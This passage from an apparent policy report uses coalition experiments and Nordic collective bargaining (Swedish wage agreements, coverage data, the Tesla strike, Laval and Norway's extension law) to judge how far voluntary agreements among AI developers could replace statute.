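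McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let players choose the threshold, the number of members an agreement needs to take effect. The 72 participants, in groups of six, voted on the threshold in each of 20 rounds and then decided whether to join, seeing each other's decisions as they came in. Contributing cost 10 and returned 4 to 5 to each group member. When every contribution was useful, groups chose a threshold of six in 72 percent of rounds, and when they did, all six joined 95 percent of the time. Groups earned 87.5 percent of the maximum, compared with between 22 and about 60 percent in three similar experiments without a membership threshold.

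In another version, contributions beyond the third were worthless, so the best arrangement was for three people to pay and three to free-ride. Groups that chose a threshold of three reached it only 47.5 percent of the time. Players often refused to join even when their refusal made the agreement fail and cost them money, and in 18 of the 31 failures the person responsible had voted for that threshold. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Companies may mind unfairness less than students do, but they have commercial reasons to care about a rival getting ahead, so the partial agreements in the table may be harder to reach than the arithmetic implies.

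Both experiments favour a high threshold. But the players had similar payoffs, the groups were small, and the software made everyone who joined pay, so nobody could sign and then cheat. A group that failed to agree could also try again in the next round, which may not be true of developers deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

### What the models leave out

The game assumes that every developer that signs also complies. Suppose all five sign, but one secretly skips the tests. It saves 10 and loses only the 4 it would have gained from its own tests, so it ends up with 16 instead of 10. The incentive to free-ride, which the clause removed, therefore returns after signing. To deter cheating, the expected penalty has to be more than 6. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty itself must be more than 24, which is over twice the cost of complying. For AI the chance of detection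 may be low, because outsiders often can't tell how thoroughly a company tested a model or whether it acted on the results.

Secret capability undermines the models' assumption that everyone knows who is in the race and what each has to lose. A developer with an unusually strong unreleased model has more to lose from a restriction than its rivals realise, and may refuse terms that look reasonable to them. A secret project can also be an outsider that the signatories don't know about. Four signatories who believe they face one outsider expect to gain 3 each, after the competitive loss. A second, hidden outsider would reduce that gain to zero, and a third would leave them losing 3 each.

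The threat of legislation also has little force outside the legislature's jurisdiction. A developer that neither operates nor sells in a country faces little risk from its laws, so p is close to zero and the developer concedes almost nothing. A national statute would not bind that developer either. Some labour laws let a government extend an agreement to firms that never signed it, but only to firms within its jurisdiction. To cover the rest, states have to play the participation game with each other, and each state that signs still has to make its own developers comply.

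## How Nordic collective agreements make and enforce labour standards

Swedish unions and employers have been dealing with free-riding and cheating in pay agreements for about a century. A collective agreement is a contract between a trade union and an employer or employers' association that sets pay and working conditions. Sweden has no statutory minimum wage, so the lowest wage a shop or hotel may pay is normally the figure in its sector's agreement, which courts will enforce.

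### The founding bargains

Danish unions and employers signed the first Nordic basic agreement, the September Compromise, in 1899. A basic agreement sets ground rules, such as the rights to organise, negotiate and strike, and usually leaves pay to other agreements. Kjellberg (2023), in *The Nordic Model of Industrial Relations*, dates Norway's to 1935, Sweden's to 1938 and Finland's to 1944.

The clearest evidence that a threat of legislation helped comes from Sweden, though Swedish workers had power well before anyone made the threat. In 1905, after a large lockout, engineering employers accepted fixed minimum wages and the right to join a union. In return, the unions accepted that employers could hire whomever they wanted. *Self-regulation versus State Regulation in Swedish Industrial Relations* (Kjellberg 2017) describes how the employers then used a secret employment bureau to recruit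 non-socialist workers. The plan failed because the workers they most wanted belonged to socialist unions. This supports Blankenburg's objection that workers' power came before the procedures.

Strikes and lockouts remained common in Sweden into the 1930s. In 1935 a government commission recommended that unions and employers write their own rules for keeping the peace, and that the state intervene only if they failed. Employers also feared laws that would restrict dismissals and lockouts. In 1938 the confederations of manual workers' unions and of private employers signed the Saltsjöbaden Agreement. According to Kjellberg, the threat of state regulation made both sides see a common interest in regulating themselves, much as Segerson and Miceli's model would predict.

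The terms were modest. Employers had to give a week's notice of layoffs, consult the union if it asked, and consider factors such as length of service when choosing whom to lay off. They still didn't have to justify a dismissal. By the late 1960s the agreements recommended at least 14 days' notice for manual workers with nine months' service. A 1971 statute then gave older workers at least two months' notice, and a 1974 statute gave six months to anyone aged 45 or over. The law required far longer notice than the agreements did, partly because the unions had turned down talks on the issue when employers wanted workers to give longer notice too.

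In the early 1930s, private employers in manufacturing, commerce and banking still refused to negotiate with office workers' unions. A 1936 statute gave unions the right to negotiate but did not oblige employers to reach an agreement. By the end of 1937, the main association of office employees had become a union and signed its first large industry agreement. This is probably the best Nordic precedent for using law to get a weak group into negotiations. But its members were employees, who could in principle strike, and employers already knew collective agreements from dealing with manual workers.

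In 1916 the Swedish journalists' union and the newspaper publishers agreed on a recommended minimum pay that was not binding. In 1935 fewer than 40 percent of the union's members were receiving it, and the two sides did not replace the recommendation with a binding collective agreement until 1954. The White House accord is more like the 1916 recommendation than the 1954 agreement.

Finland's experience shows that a law on collective agreements isn't enough either. Finland passed one in 1924, based on a German draft, when such agreements were rare there, but regular bargaining began only after the Second World War. Malmberg's *The Collective Agreement as an Instrument for Regulation of Wages*, a legal survey from the early 2000s, contrasts Finland in the 1920s with Denmark, which already had industrial relations without legislation.

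### One pay floor, from the bargaining table to the Labour Court

In Swedish wholesale and retail, the lowest agreed pay for a 20-year-old is SEK 24,258 a month, according to *The EU Minimum Wage Directive* (Selberg 2026). About 15 percent of women and 9 percent of men in the sector earned the lowest rate in 2023.

The union and the employers' association for the sector negotiate this floor, usually as part of an agreement that also covers hours, holidays and notice. Unions and employers in manufacturing settle first, and the rise in labour costs they agree on, known as the "mark", guides negotiations in other sectors. For the two years from April 2025, the mark was 6.4 percent.

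If the old agreement runs out before they settle, the union can strike after giving seven working days' notice to the National Mediation Office, a government agency. Fransson and Kjellberg (2026), in *Collective bargaining and minimum wage regime in Sweden (2026)*, describe the agency's powers. It can appoint mediators without the parties' consent and delay a strike by up to 14 days, but it can't impose a settlement. (Fransson works for the agency.)

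While a signed agreement is in force, a peace obligation forbids the parties to strike or lock out over matters it settles. Swedish statute has included this duty since 1928. The peace obligation is much of what the employer gets in return for the pay floor, along with predictable staff costs.

The agreement automatically binds every shop that belongs to the employers' association. A shop that resigns from the association remains bound until the agreement expires. Each shop also owes the union a duty to apply the agreed terms to staff who aren't members, since it could otherwise undercut the floor by hiring them. An individual contract below the floor is void. Coverage is less automatic under some agreements in neighbouring countries. Under Norway's main private-sector agreements, the union must request coverage firm by firm and have organised at least 10 percent of the workers concerned.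 The Danish threshold for shop and office staff is 50 percent.

The local union branch and the manager then adapt the agreement to their workplace. The sector's negotiators often set a minimum and a "pot" for pay rises, and the branch and the manager decide how to divide the pot. The peace obligation still applies, so the branch can't strike for more. A local deal may improve on the sector's terms but may go below them only if the sector agreement allows it.

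Some Swedish agreements went further and set no figure for wage increases. In 2022 and 2023, when many municipal staff had such agreements, municipal wages rose by 2.2 and 3.2 percent, compared with 2.9 and 4.0 percent in the private sector. Unions of teachers, nurses and doctors then demanded figures again. *Sweden* (2026), a companion report by Fransson and Kjellberg, puts the share of covered employees on "figureless" agreements at 26 percent in 2023 and 11 percent in 2025. The sectors also differed in other ways, including the municipalities' finances, but the unions evidently thought that a procedure without a figure had cost their members money.

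If the union notices that a shop pays a 20-year-old SEK 22,000 a month, its local representative raises the matter with the manager. If they can't agree, the national union and the employers' association take it up. The dispute can go to the Labour Court, a specialised court with members from the unions, the employers and the state, only if both rounds fail. Rönnmar and Iossa (2022), in *CODEBAR. Comparisons in Decentralised Bargaining*, report that the parties settle the overwhelming majority of disputes themselves.

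If the union wins in court, the shop must pay the missing wages, which come to SEK 27,096 over a year. Back pay alone would not deter an employer who expects to go undetected most of the time. Swedish courts can therefore add punitive damages, which reflect the union's interest in having employers respect the agreement as well as any financial loss. If unions caught one such case in four, the punitive damages would have to exceed SEK 81,288 to make underpayment unprofitable.

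The union brings the case. If it declines, a member can sue, but in an ordinary district court rather than the labour court. The other Nordic countries also have labour courts, but differ in what happens after a breach or when talks fail. The middle column is based on Malmberg, and its details may be out of date. The last column is based on Kjellberg.

| | Employer's penalty for breaking an agreement | State's role when talks fail |
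|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Punitive damages, no statutory cap | Mediates and can delay a strike |
| Denmark | Punitive damages, no statutory cap | Has often turned mediators' proposals into law |
| Norway | Compensation for financial loss only | Can impose arbitration |
| Finland | Punitive damages for conscious or obvious breaches, capped at about €24,000 | Has a tradition of three-way deals with unions and employers |

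Under Norway's rule, a union usually has little to claim when an employer underpays a non-member, because the union itself has lost no money.

### Firms that stay outside

An employer outside the employers' association has no obligation by default to pay the agreed minimum wage. Finland and Norway have laws that can extend an agreement to firms that never signed it, but Sweden relies on unions to bring those firms under the agreement. The union offers a substitute agreement (in Swedish, *hängavtal*), by which the employer accepts the sector's collective agreement without joining the association. The employer can usually only accept or reject the terms, not negotiate them.

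If an employer refuses to sign a collective agreement, the union can strike or tell its members not to work there. Other unions can then take sympathy action, which is industrial action in support of a union in dispute with another employer. For example, drivers might stop deliveries. Swedish law allows sympathy action even by workers whose own agreements are in force, and doesn't require it to be proportionate to the dispute. Malmberg judged such action "usually very effective". Employers were once the keenest defenders of sympathy action, because it let them escalate a small dispute into a large lockout, but their confederation has wanted to ban it since the 1990s.

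Unions seldom have to take industrial action to get an agreement. Fransson and Kjellberg count 8,000 to 10,000 firms a year that gain an agreement by joining an employers' association and another 2,000 to 4,000 that sign a substitute agreement. Industrial action produces only about two to ten new agreements a year. The threat of it presumably persuades some of the other firms, but these figures don't show how many fear a strike and how many simply want industrial peace or the association's help.

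The system depends on willing employers more than its reputation for strong unions suggests. Selberg points out that coverage depends on what employers do, not on how many workers join a union, and that it could fall quickly if large companies changed their minds. Some technology companies already resist collective agreements, including Spotify and Tesla, where mechanics went on strike in October 2023.

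A firm can legally refuse to sign a substitute agreement, so the agreement does not bind it as a statute would. But if it refuses, workers can stop its deliveries without needing the legislature's permission each time. None of the signatories to the White House accord can put similar pressure on a developer that doesn't join.

### The law underneath

Sweden regulates pay with very little law about pay and a great deal of law about bargaining. The constitution protects the right to strike. Most of the rest is in the Codetermination Act of 1976, which absorbed the older statutes on agreements and negotiation:

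- An employer may not punish anyone for joining a union. A dismissal for that reason is invalid, and the employer owes damages.
- An employer must negotiate with any union that has a member in the workplace. It has to turn up, give reasons and listen, but it doesn't have to compromise.
- Before an important change, such as a restructuring, an employer with a collective agreement must start negotiations with the union. If they fail, the employer decides.
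- That employer must also keep the union informed about production, finances and personnel policy, without waiting for it to ask.

A separate act of 1974 gives workplace representatives paid time for union duties and extra protection against dismissal.

Much of the remaining labour law is semi-mandatory, rather like the Dutch Working Hours Act. Collective agreements can replace parts of the statutes on working time, holidays and job security, even with terms that are worse for workers. For instance, the Employment Protection Act generally protects longer-serving staff in a layoff, but an employer that wants to keep a recent recruit with rare skills can agree a different order of layoffs with the union. This gives unions something valuable to trade and employers a reason to sign that doesn't depend on strikes. Danish, Norwegian and Finnish law has similar provisions, but usually lets only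 national unions agree to depart from the statute, because they are harder to pressure than local branches. The parties can't bargain away rights that come from EU law.

Whether this bargaining replaced law or was created by it depends on the period. The Swedish legal scholar Ann Numhauser-Henning, whose work Kjellberg discusses, calls the early system "genuine self-regulation". In her account, the 1928 statutes on agreements and the Labour Court mostly put into law what unions and employers already did. That seems right for manual workers, but office staff needed the 1936 law.

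The unions themselves later turned to parliament for a stronger duty to consult than the one they had bargained for. They understood a 1966 agreement to require employers to consult them before large layoffs, but employers often did not. In 1969 the Metalworkers' Union abandoned the tradition of settling such matters by agreement, and the Codetermination Act followed. Its drafters expected unions and private employers to add a collective agreement on codetermination, which they did only in 1982. The unions' own strength made their threat to seek legislation credible.

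The system also depends on the state in less obvious ways. Swedish unions run most of the country's unemployment funds, which have long been a reason to join a union. In 2007 a centre-right government sharply raised the funds' fees, and Kjellberg attributes about two-thirds of the unions' heavy membership losses in 2007 and 2008 to the government's policy. Unions and employers need the Labour Court to settle what their agreements mean, but in the winter of 2025–26 it suspended a substantial part of its work for lack of money.

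Sweden is therefore good evidence that agreements can replace a statute on the substance of a standard, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without statutes on other matters.

### Who checks the wages

In Sweden, unions alone monitor compliance with collective agreements, with minor exceptions, according to Fransson and Kjellberg. No inspectorate checks whether employers pay the agreed wage. Union monitoring can work very well where a representative works alongside the people affected, knows what they should earn and hears their complaints.

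In almost all unions, the share of members with such a representative at their workplace has fallen for many years. Unionen, the largest union, grew from 450,000 active members in 2012 to 625,000 in 2024, while its representatives fell from 33,300 to 30,500, or from one for every 14 members to one for every 20. In the Maintenance Union, whose members look after buildings, only 29 percent had a union branch at work in 2024. The Hotel and Restaurant Workers' Union had 85 workplace branches in 2011 and 51 in 2021, though it has since reported an increase. Fransson and Kjellberg note that Unionen has also begun to reverse its decline in representatives, with expensive campaigns.

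Employers are worried too. Some members of Fastigo, an employers' association for property companies, have asked it how to set up union branches, because they have nobody to negotiate with. Mattias Dahl, who handles bargaining for the main employers' confederation, said in 2021 that the system was holding together but "creaking significantly".

One response has been to relax the duty to consult. In 2025, three agreements in the technology sector allowed firms with up to 50 employees and no union representative to inform staff directly and negotiate with a union official only on major issues. The unions accepted this and a smaller pay rise in exchange for one extra day off a year. Unionen's chief negotiator thought the change might encourage employees to set up union branches, but admitted that it could also give employers a reason to discourage them. Semi-mandatory law allows such trades,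 including those that weaken the means of enforcement.

The most serious gap is in the protection of temporary migrant workers. In berry-picking, forest planting, construction and some other work, employers sometimes pay them less than the agreed minimum, often while committing other offences. These workers are unlikely to belong to a Swedish union or to stay long enough to pursue a claim. The official coverage figures, the system's best-known statistic, leave out posted workers and seasonal migrants, the people most exposed to underpayment.

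The Swedish state has set its own wage floor for labour migrants from outside the EU. Since 2023, most have needed a job paying at least 80 percent of the median wage to get a work permit, but seasonal workers are exempt. Enforcement of this rule has problems too. The Swedish National Audit Office's *The Swedish Migration Agency's work permit checks* (2026) found that the agency had granted permits to employers it had previously judged unscrupulous, without investigating the new applications more closely.

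Public purchasing could fill part of the gap, because the state can refuse to buy from firms that undercut the agreements. Since 2017, Swedish public bodies have had to set minimum terms on pay, holidays and working hours in larger contracts where there is a risk of unfair conditions. They can require a supplier to match a collective agreement's minimum terms, but not to sign the agreement. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Government agencies rarely demand decent working conditions among suppliers* (2025) examined contracts in high-risk industries that were large enough for the rule to apply. Agencies had assessed the need for labour terms in only half of these contracts and included such terms in only a third. Of the agencies examined, only the Transport Administration regularly monitored the terms in detail.

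An agency that ignores the rule faces no sanction. A fuller summary of the audit, *Conditions of labour law in public procurement* (2025), concludes that the 2017 change had no tangible impact because the law is hard to apply, agencies get too little support and supervision is weak.

This finding is at least as much a problem for supporters of statute as for supporters of bargaining. The unions had negotiated the standards, and parliament had passed a law requiring agencies to use them, but nobody enforced the requirement. A statutory minimum wage would not protect a berry-picker either if no inspector visited the forest. But it could add a public authority responsible for inspecting, which the Swedish system lacks for wages.

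### What defenders of the model say

Defenders argue that agreements fit the work better than a statute could. A negotiator for hotels can write rules about night shifts that would make no sense in a bank, and a local branch can adjust them further. During the financial crisis, unions and employers agreed in 2009 to allow temporary cuts in hours and pay to save jobs. In 2025, after two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, they rewrote overtime rules for part-time staff in agreements covering 83 percent of employees with a collective agreement. They did this in one bargaining round without a strike, though the issue came up in more than half of the round's 18 mediations.

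Sweden also loses few working days to industrial disputes. Between 2014 and 2023 it lost an average of 3,300 a year, compared with 38,000 in Denmark, 91,000 in Norway and 203,000 in Finland, each of which has a little over half Sweden's population. But all four countries rely on collective agreements, so bargaining alone can't explain Sweden's low figure. In 2024, a nurses' strike and the Tesla dispute pushed Sweden's total to about 45,700 days.

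Defenders also say that people respect rules more when their own organisations wrote them. Unions and employers both fight hard to keep the system, which is some indirect evidence for this. Ozols et al, who interviewed union representatives in 13 EU countries, report that unions in many of those countries support the EU's minimum wage directive while Danish and Swedish unions oppose it. Employers oppose it everywhere. Social Europe's *A minimum wage directive could undermine the Nordic model* argues that the model has contributed to high employment and wage growth while largely avoiding government intervention. But unions and employers would also defend a system that gives them power, whether or not it served people outside it.

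Numhauser-Henning makes what may be the strongest argument, that agreements allow a degree of control in each workplace "that the legislator can only dream of". This is hard to dispute where a union has a representative on site, and few inspectorates could match that control. But 71 percent of the Maintenance Union's members have no branch at work and depend on a regional official who may be responsible for many other workplaces.

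## Who is left outside: coverage figures, the Tesla strike and Norway's extension law

Union membership has fallen, but in Sweden the share of employees with a collective agreement has stayed between 88 and 90 percent since 2005. It was 88 percent in 2024, and *Kollektivavtalstäckning och arbetsmarknadens organisationer 2025* (Ljunglöf, 2025) gives the same figure for 2025. In the private sector, where all the variation occurs, the share has stayed between 80 and 85 percent.

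By contrast, union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, fell among blue-collar workers from 77 percent in 2006 to 58 percent in 2024. Arena Idé (2026), a Swedish think tank, puts it at 59 percent in 2025. White-collar density was 74 percent, three points below its 2006 level. Ljunglöf's figure for blue-collar workers is lower, at 54 percent, perhaps partly because it includes everyone aged 15 to 74.

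### Why coverage held up while membership fell

A Swedish collective agreement also covers non-members, so the pay floor stays the same if half a firm's staff leave the union. Fransson and Kjellberg attribute Sweden's stable coverage mainly to the high membership of employers' associations. In 2021, 71 percent of private-sector employees worked for firms with an agreement through an association, and another 6 percent for firms with substitute agreements.

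The other Nordic countries suggest this explanation is right but incomplete. In the table below, the density figures and Norway's coverage come from *Organisasjonsgrader, tariffavtaledekning og arbeidskonflikter 2023 og 2024* (2025), published by Fafo, a Norwegian labour research institute. The Danish and Finnish coverage figures are a few years older and come from Dølvik (2022), in *Strengthening the Nordic working life model*. Employer density is the share of private-sector employees whose firm belongs to an employers' association.

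| | Union density | Employer density | Private-sector coverage | Private-sector coverage including extended agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 69% | 84% | 83% | no extension law |
| Denmark | 67% | 53% | 73% | no extension law |
| Finland | 51% | 64% | 65% | 84% |
| Norway | 52% | 75% | 48% | 59% |

Norwegian employers are nearly as well organised as Swedish ones, but far fewer of their employees are covered by a collective agreement. Alsos and Blinkenberg (2026), in *Utvidelse av tariffavtaledekningen*, attribute this partly to Norwegian firms being able to join an employers' association without adopting its agreement. Dølvik calculates that if such firms were as rare in Norway as in Sweden, Norway's private-sector coverage would have been above 70 percent instead of 46. The calculation assumes that these firms would remain members if membership bound them to the agreement, and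 some would presumably leave. Similarly, a trade association of AI developers would add little to coverage unless membership bound them to an agreement.

Denmark has the opposite pattern, with coverage well above employer density. Dølvik attributes this partly to national law and partly to unions' ability to reach agreements with firms outside the employer associations.

Unions still matter to coverage, even where it depends mainly on employers' associations. Alsos and Blinkenberg cite a report by UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, which compared countries across Europe. Coverage closely followed union density in countries where governments seldom extend agreements to outsiders. In countries where governments extend them widely, coverage was close to 80 percent or higher regardless of density. Sweden's coverage may therefore partly reflect habits that employers formed when unions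 were stronger.

There is some sign of weakening. About 7,500 Swedish firms gained an agreement in 2025 by joining an association, a number that had fallen two years in a row. New substitute agreements rose by about 400, to just over 2,000. Ljunglöf warns that administrative changes at the company that keeps the register may affect the comparison. None of this has reduced overall coverage so far.

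Dølvik reported in 2022 that coverage had fallen in most Nordic countries since 2000. In Norway's private sector, however, it fell only from 50 percent at the start of the century to 45 percent around 2010, and had recovered to 48 percent by 2023.

### What the percentages count

Denmark has no central register of collective agreements, and its two main estimates of coverage differ by 13 percentage points. The Confederation of Danish Employers put coverage at 82 percent in 2023. It uses reports from its member organisations, counts the whole public sector, and estimates the rest of the private sector, where agreements are hardest to trace.

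Høgedahl and Esbjerg (2025), in *Kollektiv overenskomstdækning i Danmark*, instead used a July 2025 survey of employees. In it, 69 percent said they had an agreement, 23 percent said they had none and 9 percent didn't know. Even if everyone who didn't know had one, coverage would be only 78 percent. But just 38 percent of the sample responded, and earlier research found that many employees are unsure whether an agreement applies to them. Migrants and unskilled workers are also less likely to answer surveys. It would be unwise to treat either number as exact.

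The survey also found free-riding by employees. Half of those outside any union said they had an agreement, as did 58 percent of the members of "yellow" unions, which sign few agreements of their own and mostly rely on those other unions negotiate. Danish union density falls from 67 to 53 percent when yellow unions are excluded.

Norway's figures come from registers. Fafo counts everyone who works for an employer with an agreement, and identifies these employers mainly through an early-retirement scheme linked to agreements. On this measure, coverage in 2023 was 48 percent in the private sector and 65 percent overall. The method misses some agreements, but it also counts employees whose jobs are not covered by their employer's agreement. In a 2019 survey of Norwegian employees, the figures were 55 and 71 percent. Asking employees gave a higher figure in Norway but a lower one in Denmark,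 so no simple correction would make the two countries comparable.

Dølvik's lower figure for Finland counts employees whose firms have an agreement, and the higher one adds employees covered by extended agreements. A country can therefore match Sweden's coverage with far fewer union members and organised employers if its government makes agreements binding on firms outside them.

### Who lacks an agreement in Sweden

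About 545,000 Swedish employees had no collective agreement in 2025, all of them in the private sector. Half worked in firms with fewer than ten staff. Agreements covered 44 percent of employees in those firms, compared with 99 percent in firms with at least 500. Among white-collar staff in the smallest firms, coverage was 30 percent.

Information and communication had the lowest coverage of any industry, at 55 percent in 2024. In 2025 it was 52 percent for men and 55 percent for women. This industry and professional services such as law and accounting employ more than half of the private-sector white-collar staff without an agreement.

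Many of these people are well paid. Høgedahl and Esbjerg note that many Danish graduates in the private sector prefer to negotiate alone because they expect to do better. The lack of an agreement may not matter much to a programmer, but it leaves a dishwasher with no pay floor. Still, an AI developer's staff would work in the industry where Swedish collective bargaining covers the fewest people.

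Besides posted and seasonal workers, Ljunglöf's figures exclude some of the people with the most to lose: anyone earning less than SEK 12,000 a month and anyone working less than 5 percent of full time. Coverage among the lowest paid could therefore be lower than the published figures suggest.

### The Tesla strike

Tesla has about 400 employees in Sweden, where it sells and services cars but doesn't make them. On 27 October 2023 the metalworkers' union, IF Metall, called its members at Tesla's workshops out on strike to get the company's Swedish subsidiary to sign a collective agreement. Tesla has a policy of not bargaining collectively, and said its staff already had terms at least as good as those the union demanded, according to Reuters' *Sweden's IF Metall ends Tesla strike after carmaker buys out union members* (2026).

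Accounts differ on how many people walked out. Social Europe's *Tesla outlasted the world's strongest union movement* (2026) reports about 40 mechanics at ten workshops, rising to about 80 at the strike's height. The Next Web's *Tesla ended Sweden's longest strike by buying out every last striker* (2026) reports about 120 at seven workshops. Both counts are small, and roughly 40 percent of the union's members at Tesla did not join.

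The sympathy action was much larger, involving fourteen unions from four countries. Their members stopped delivering Tesla's post, cleaning its premises and collecting its waste. Electricians refused to work on its workshops and charging stations, and dockers in the Nordic ports refused to unload its cars.

Tesla got around most of this. It brought cars in by lorry and passenger ferry. When a blockade stopped a Swedish factory from supplying a safety component, Tesla moved production abroad. It replaced strikers with staff from its workshops in at least 14 European countries, using EU posted-worker rules, which let employers send staff temporarily to another member state. It also sued the postal operator, the Swedish Transport Agency and electricity network companies. By August 2026 it had lost every case except one, which was still before the Supreme Court. Tesla sold and repaired cars throughout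 the strike.

By September 2025 the state's mediators had given up. During the spring of 2026 the strikers grew unhappy with their union, as Dagens Arbete's *Simon Petersson om den kritiserade jojo-strejken* (2026) describes. They complained about how it had handled tax on their strike pay and about having to do 40 hours of picket duty. Many also opposed what the magazine calls the "yo-yo strike", a new tactic in which the union sent strikers back to work, planning to call them out again later to put more pressure on the company.

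Tesla offered the strikers money to leave. The buy-outs accelerated in June, and soon every striker in Malmö had gone. Simon Petersson, who leads the union's bargaining, told the remaining strikers about Malmö and suspects the news persuaded more of them to accept. The severance deals included confidentiality clauses. B.T.'s *En knap tre år lang strejke mod Tesla i Sverige slutter* (2026) reports that Tesla paid about 80 people to leave.

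On 13 August 2026 IF Metall announced that it had no strikers left at Tesla. It ended all action on 19 August, after 1,027 days, without an agreement.

### Why the union lost

IF Metall blames the employer, calling Tesla "an entirely exceptional employer" in a statement that appears in IndustriALL's *IF Metall ends industrial action against Tesla after almost three years*. Social Europe provides good evidence for this. It notes that 98 percent of blue-collar workers in Swedish firms of Tesla's size have a collective agreement, and argues that a similar firm with production and suppliers in Sweden would have been negotiating within weeks. The union also has a reason to describe Tesla as unique, since its threats against other firms work better if those firms expect it to win.

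Others put some of the blame on the union. In *Tesla-streiken er over. Forbundsleder tar selvkritikk* (Slørdal, 2026), the union's president, Marie Nilsson, admits that it waited too long to start organising after Tesla arrived in Sweden in 2013. German Bender, a researcher who wrote a book about the strike, expected the union to lose but was surprised that the union had partly caused the outcome itself. Petersson says the union knew that the yo-yo strike could lead to buy-outs, but felt it had to escalate because nothing else had directly threatened Tesla's business. If so, the tactic may better explain why the strike ended in 2026 than why Tesla never signed.

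Social Europe also sees a wider weakness in the system's dependence on norms that most firms respect but none has to. A multinational can move goods, staff and production across borders more easily than unions can organise across them.

A small local workforce makes this worse. The size of the payments is secret, but at a hypothetical SEK 2 million each, buying out 80 people would cost SEK 160 million, which is little for a company with annual revenue of tens of billions of dollars. Tesla presumably also considered that an agreement in Sweden might encourage unions in Germany or the United States.

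These explanations fit together fairly well. Any rich company with few local staff could probably resist a Swedish union in the same way, but very few have wanted to. Frontier AI developers are rich, and most employ few people in any one foreign country. If one refused to sign an agreement abroad, Tesla's record would probably be a better guide to the outcome than the Swedish average.

### Foreign contractors and the Laval judgment

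The courts had already taken away some of Swedish unions' power over outsiders. In 2004 Laval, a Latvian construction company, sent workers to renovate a school in Vaxholm, near Stockholm. The Swedish builders' union demanded that Laval sign the Swedish construction agreement and negotiate a wage for the site. Laval refused, having signed an agreement with a Latvian union. The builders' union blockaded the site, and electricians joined in sympathy. Laval's workers went home, and its Swedish subsidiary went bankrupt.

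On 18 December 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against the unions. It recognised the right to strike as fundamental, but found that the blockade restricted Laval's freedom to provide services in another member state. Unions could justify such a restriction to secure the minimum terms listed in the EU's directive on posted workers, but not to demand more or to force a foreign firm into pay negotiations with no clear rule on what it would have to pay.

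The Swedish Labour Court later ordered the unions to pay damages. In 2010 Sweden limited industrial action against foreign contractors to demands for minimum terms, and banned it if the contractor could show that its workers already had terms at least as good. Parliament removed the ban in 2017 but kept the limit on what unions could demand.

The judgment turned local bargaining, a strength of the Swedish system, into a legal problem because a foreign firm can't look up in advance what it will produce. A statutory minimum wage or a published, legally binding rate avoids this problem. The judgment did not protect Tesla, because the union's dispute was with a Swedish subsidiary. But Tesla brought in replacement workers under the same EU rules on posted workers that had limited unions in the earlier case.

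### How Norway extends agreements

Norway passed an extension law in 1993, as it prepared to join the European Economic Area, and first used it when the EU expanded eastwards in 2004. The law aims to give foreign workers terms equal to those of Norwegians and to prevent unfair competition. It works like this:

1. Unions and employers negotiate a nationwide agreement in the ordinary way.
2. An organisation that signed the agreement asks the Tariff Board, a public body with neutral members as well as members from both sides, to extend it.
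3. The Board looks for documented evidence that foreign workers do the work, or may come to do it, on worse terms overall than the agreement provides or than are normal for the place and occupation.
4. If it finds such evidence, it can issue a regulation that makes parts of the agreement binding on every employer in the trade. These are mostly minimum pay rates, sometimes with rules on working hours, shift supplements, travel, food and lodging.
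5. The Labour Inspection Authority checks whether employers comply. Workers whose employer doesn't pay can also claim the money from contractors further up the chain.

By 2025 the Board had extended agreements in farming, fish processing, shipbuilding, construction, electrical work, hotels and restaurants, cleaning, and parts of road transport. It can't extend an agreement merely because few firms have signed it.

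Other countries require an agreement to cover much of its industry before it can be extended. The Netherlands has required 55 percent. Finland normally requires more than half, but makes exceptions where bargaining is well established. Portugal introduced a 50 percent rule in 2011, and Alsos and Blinkenberg report that it extended no agreements between 2011 and 2012. The government relaxed the rule in 2014 for associations with many small firms, and extensions resumed. A coverage test protects outsiders from rules that only a minority negotiated, but unlike Norway's test, it makes extension least available where bargaining is weakest.

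Fafo estimates that in 2023 Norway's extension law reached about 239,000 people working for firms that had no agreement of their own, plus roughly 17,000 temporary agency staff. Counting the extended sectors raises overall coverage from 65 to 72 percent. About half of the employees who worked in Norway but lived abroad were in jobs with extended terms, and the great majority of them had employers with no agreement.

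These figures measure legal coverage, and some covered workers may not receive the minimum rate. Comparing wages between trades would not show whether the law raised low pay, because the Board chooses trades where it has evidence of poor terms. A fair test would track pay in the same occupations before and after an extension, compare it with pay in similar occupations without one, and adjust for changes in who does the work.

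Extension also gives workers less than an ordinary agreement does. It doesn't give them a workplace representative or a say in how the firm is run, which is why Norwegian statistics normally don't count them as covered. If Sweden had an extension law, the government could have imposed a pay floor on Tesla without a strike. But Tesla said it already paid at least as much as the union demanded, so a pay floor might have changed very little for its mechanics.

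Some unions might worry that a legal pay floor gives workers less reason to join and firms less reason to sign agreements. The Norwegian totals show no obvious effect of this kind. Excluding extended agreements, private-sector coverage was 46 percent in 2016 and 48 percent in 2023. Coverage could still have fallen in particular trades.

An extended rate is partly a bargain and partly a statute, because unions and employers negotiate the figure and the state requires everyone in the trade to pay it. This solves the free-riding problem inside Norway without requiring each outsider's consent, but it needs a negotiated agreement first. Extending an AI safety agreement would need one too.

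### Denmark's case against the minimum wage directive

Denmark and Sweden have resisted even EU laws meant to support bargaining. The EU's 2022 Minimum Wage Directive set out how governments with a statutory minimum wage should fix and update the rate. Every member state is also expected to promote collective bargaining, and any state with coverage below 80 percent has to draw up an action plan. The directive doesn't require a country without a statutory minimum to introduce one.

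Danish and Swedish unions nevertheless feared that employers would use a European standard to undermine their agreements. Denmark, supported by Sweden, asked the European Court of Justice to annul the directive, arguing that the EU's treaties leave pay and the right of association to member states. Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal defended the directive. In January 2025 the Court's Advocate General issued a non-binding opinion recommending that the Court annul the whole directive.

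The Court's judgment of 11 November 2025 did not go nearly as far. It annulled two provisions on statutory minimum wages because they interfered directly in setting pay. One listed criteria that governments had to consider when setting and updating the rate, and the other stopped automatic indexation from lowering it. The Court upheld the rest, including the duty to promote bargaining, and rejected Denmark's argument about the right of association.

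Denmark therefore succeeded only in challenging two provisions that had never applied to it, and the part that could apply still stands. Whether Denmark needs an action plan depends on how it measures coverage. The employers' estimate of 82 percent is just above the threshold, while the employee survey puts coverage below it, even if everyone who answered "don't know" is counted as covered.

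## Outcome studies of negotiated agreements on pollution and factory safety

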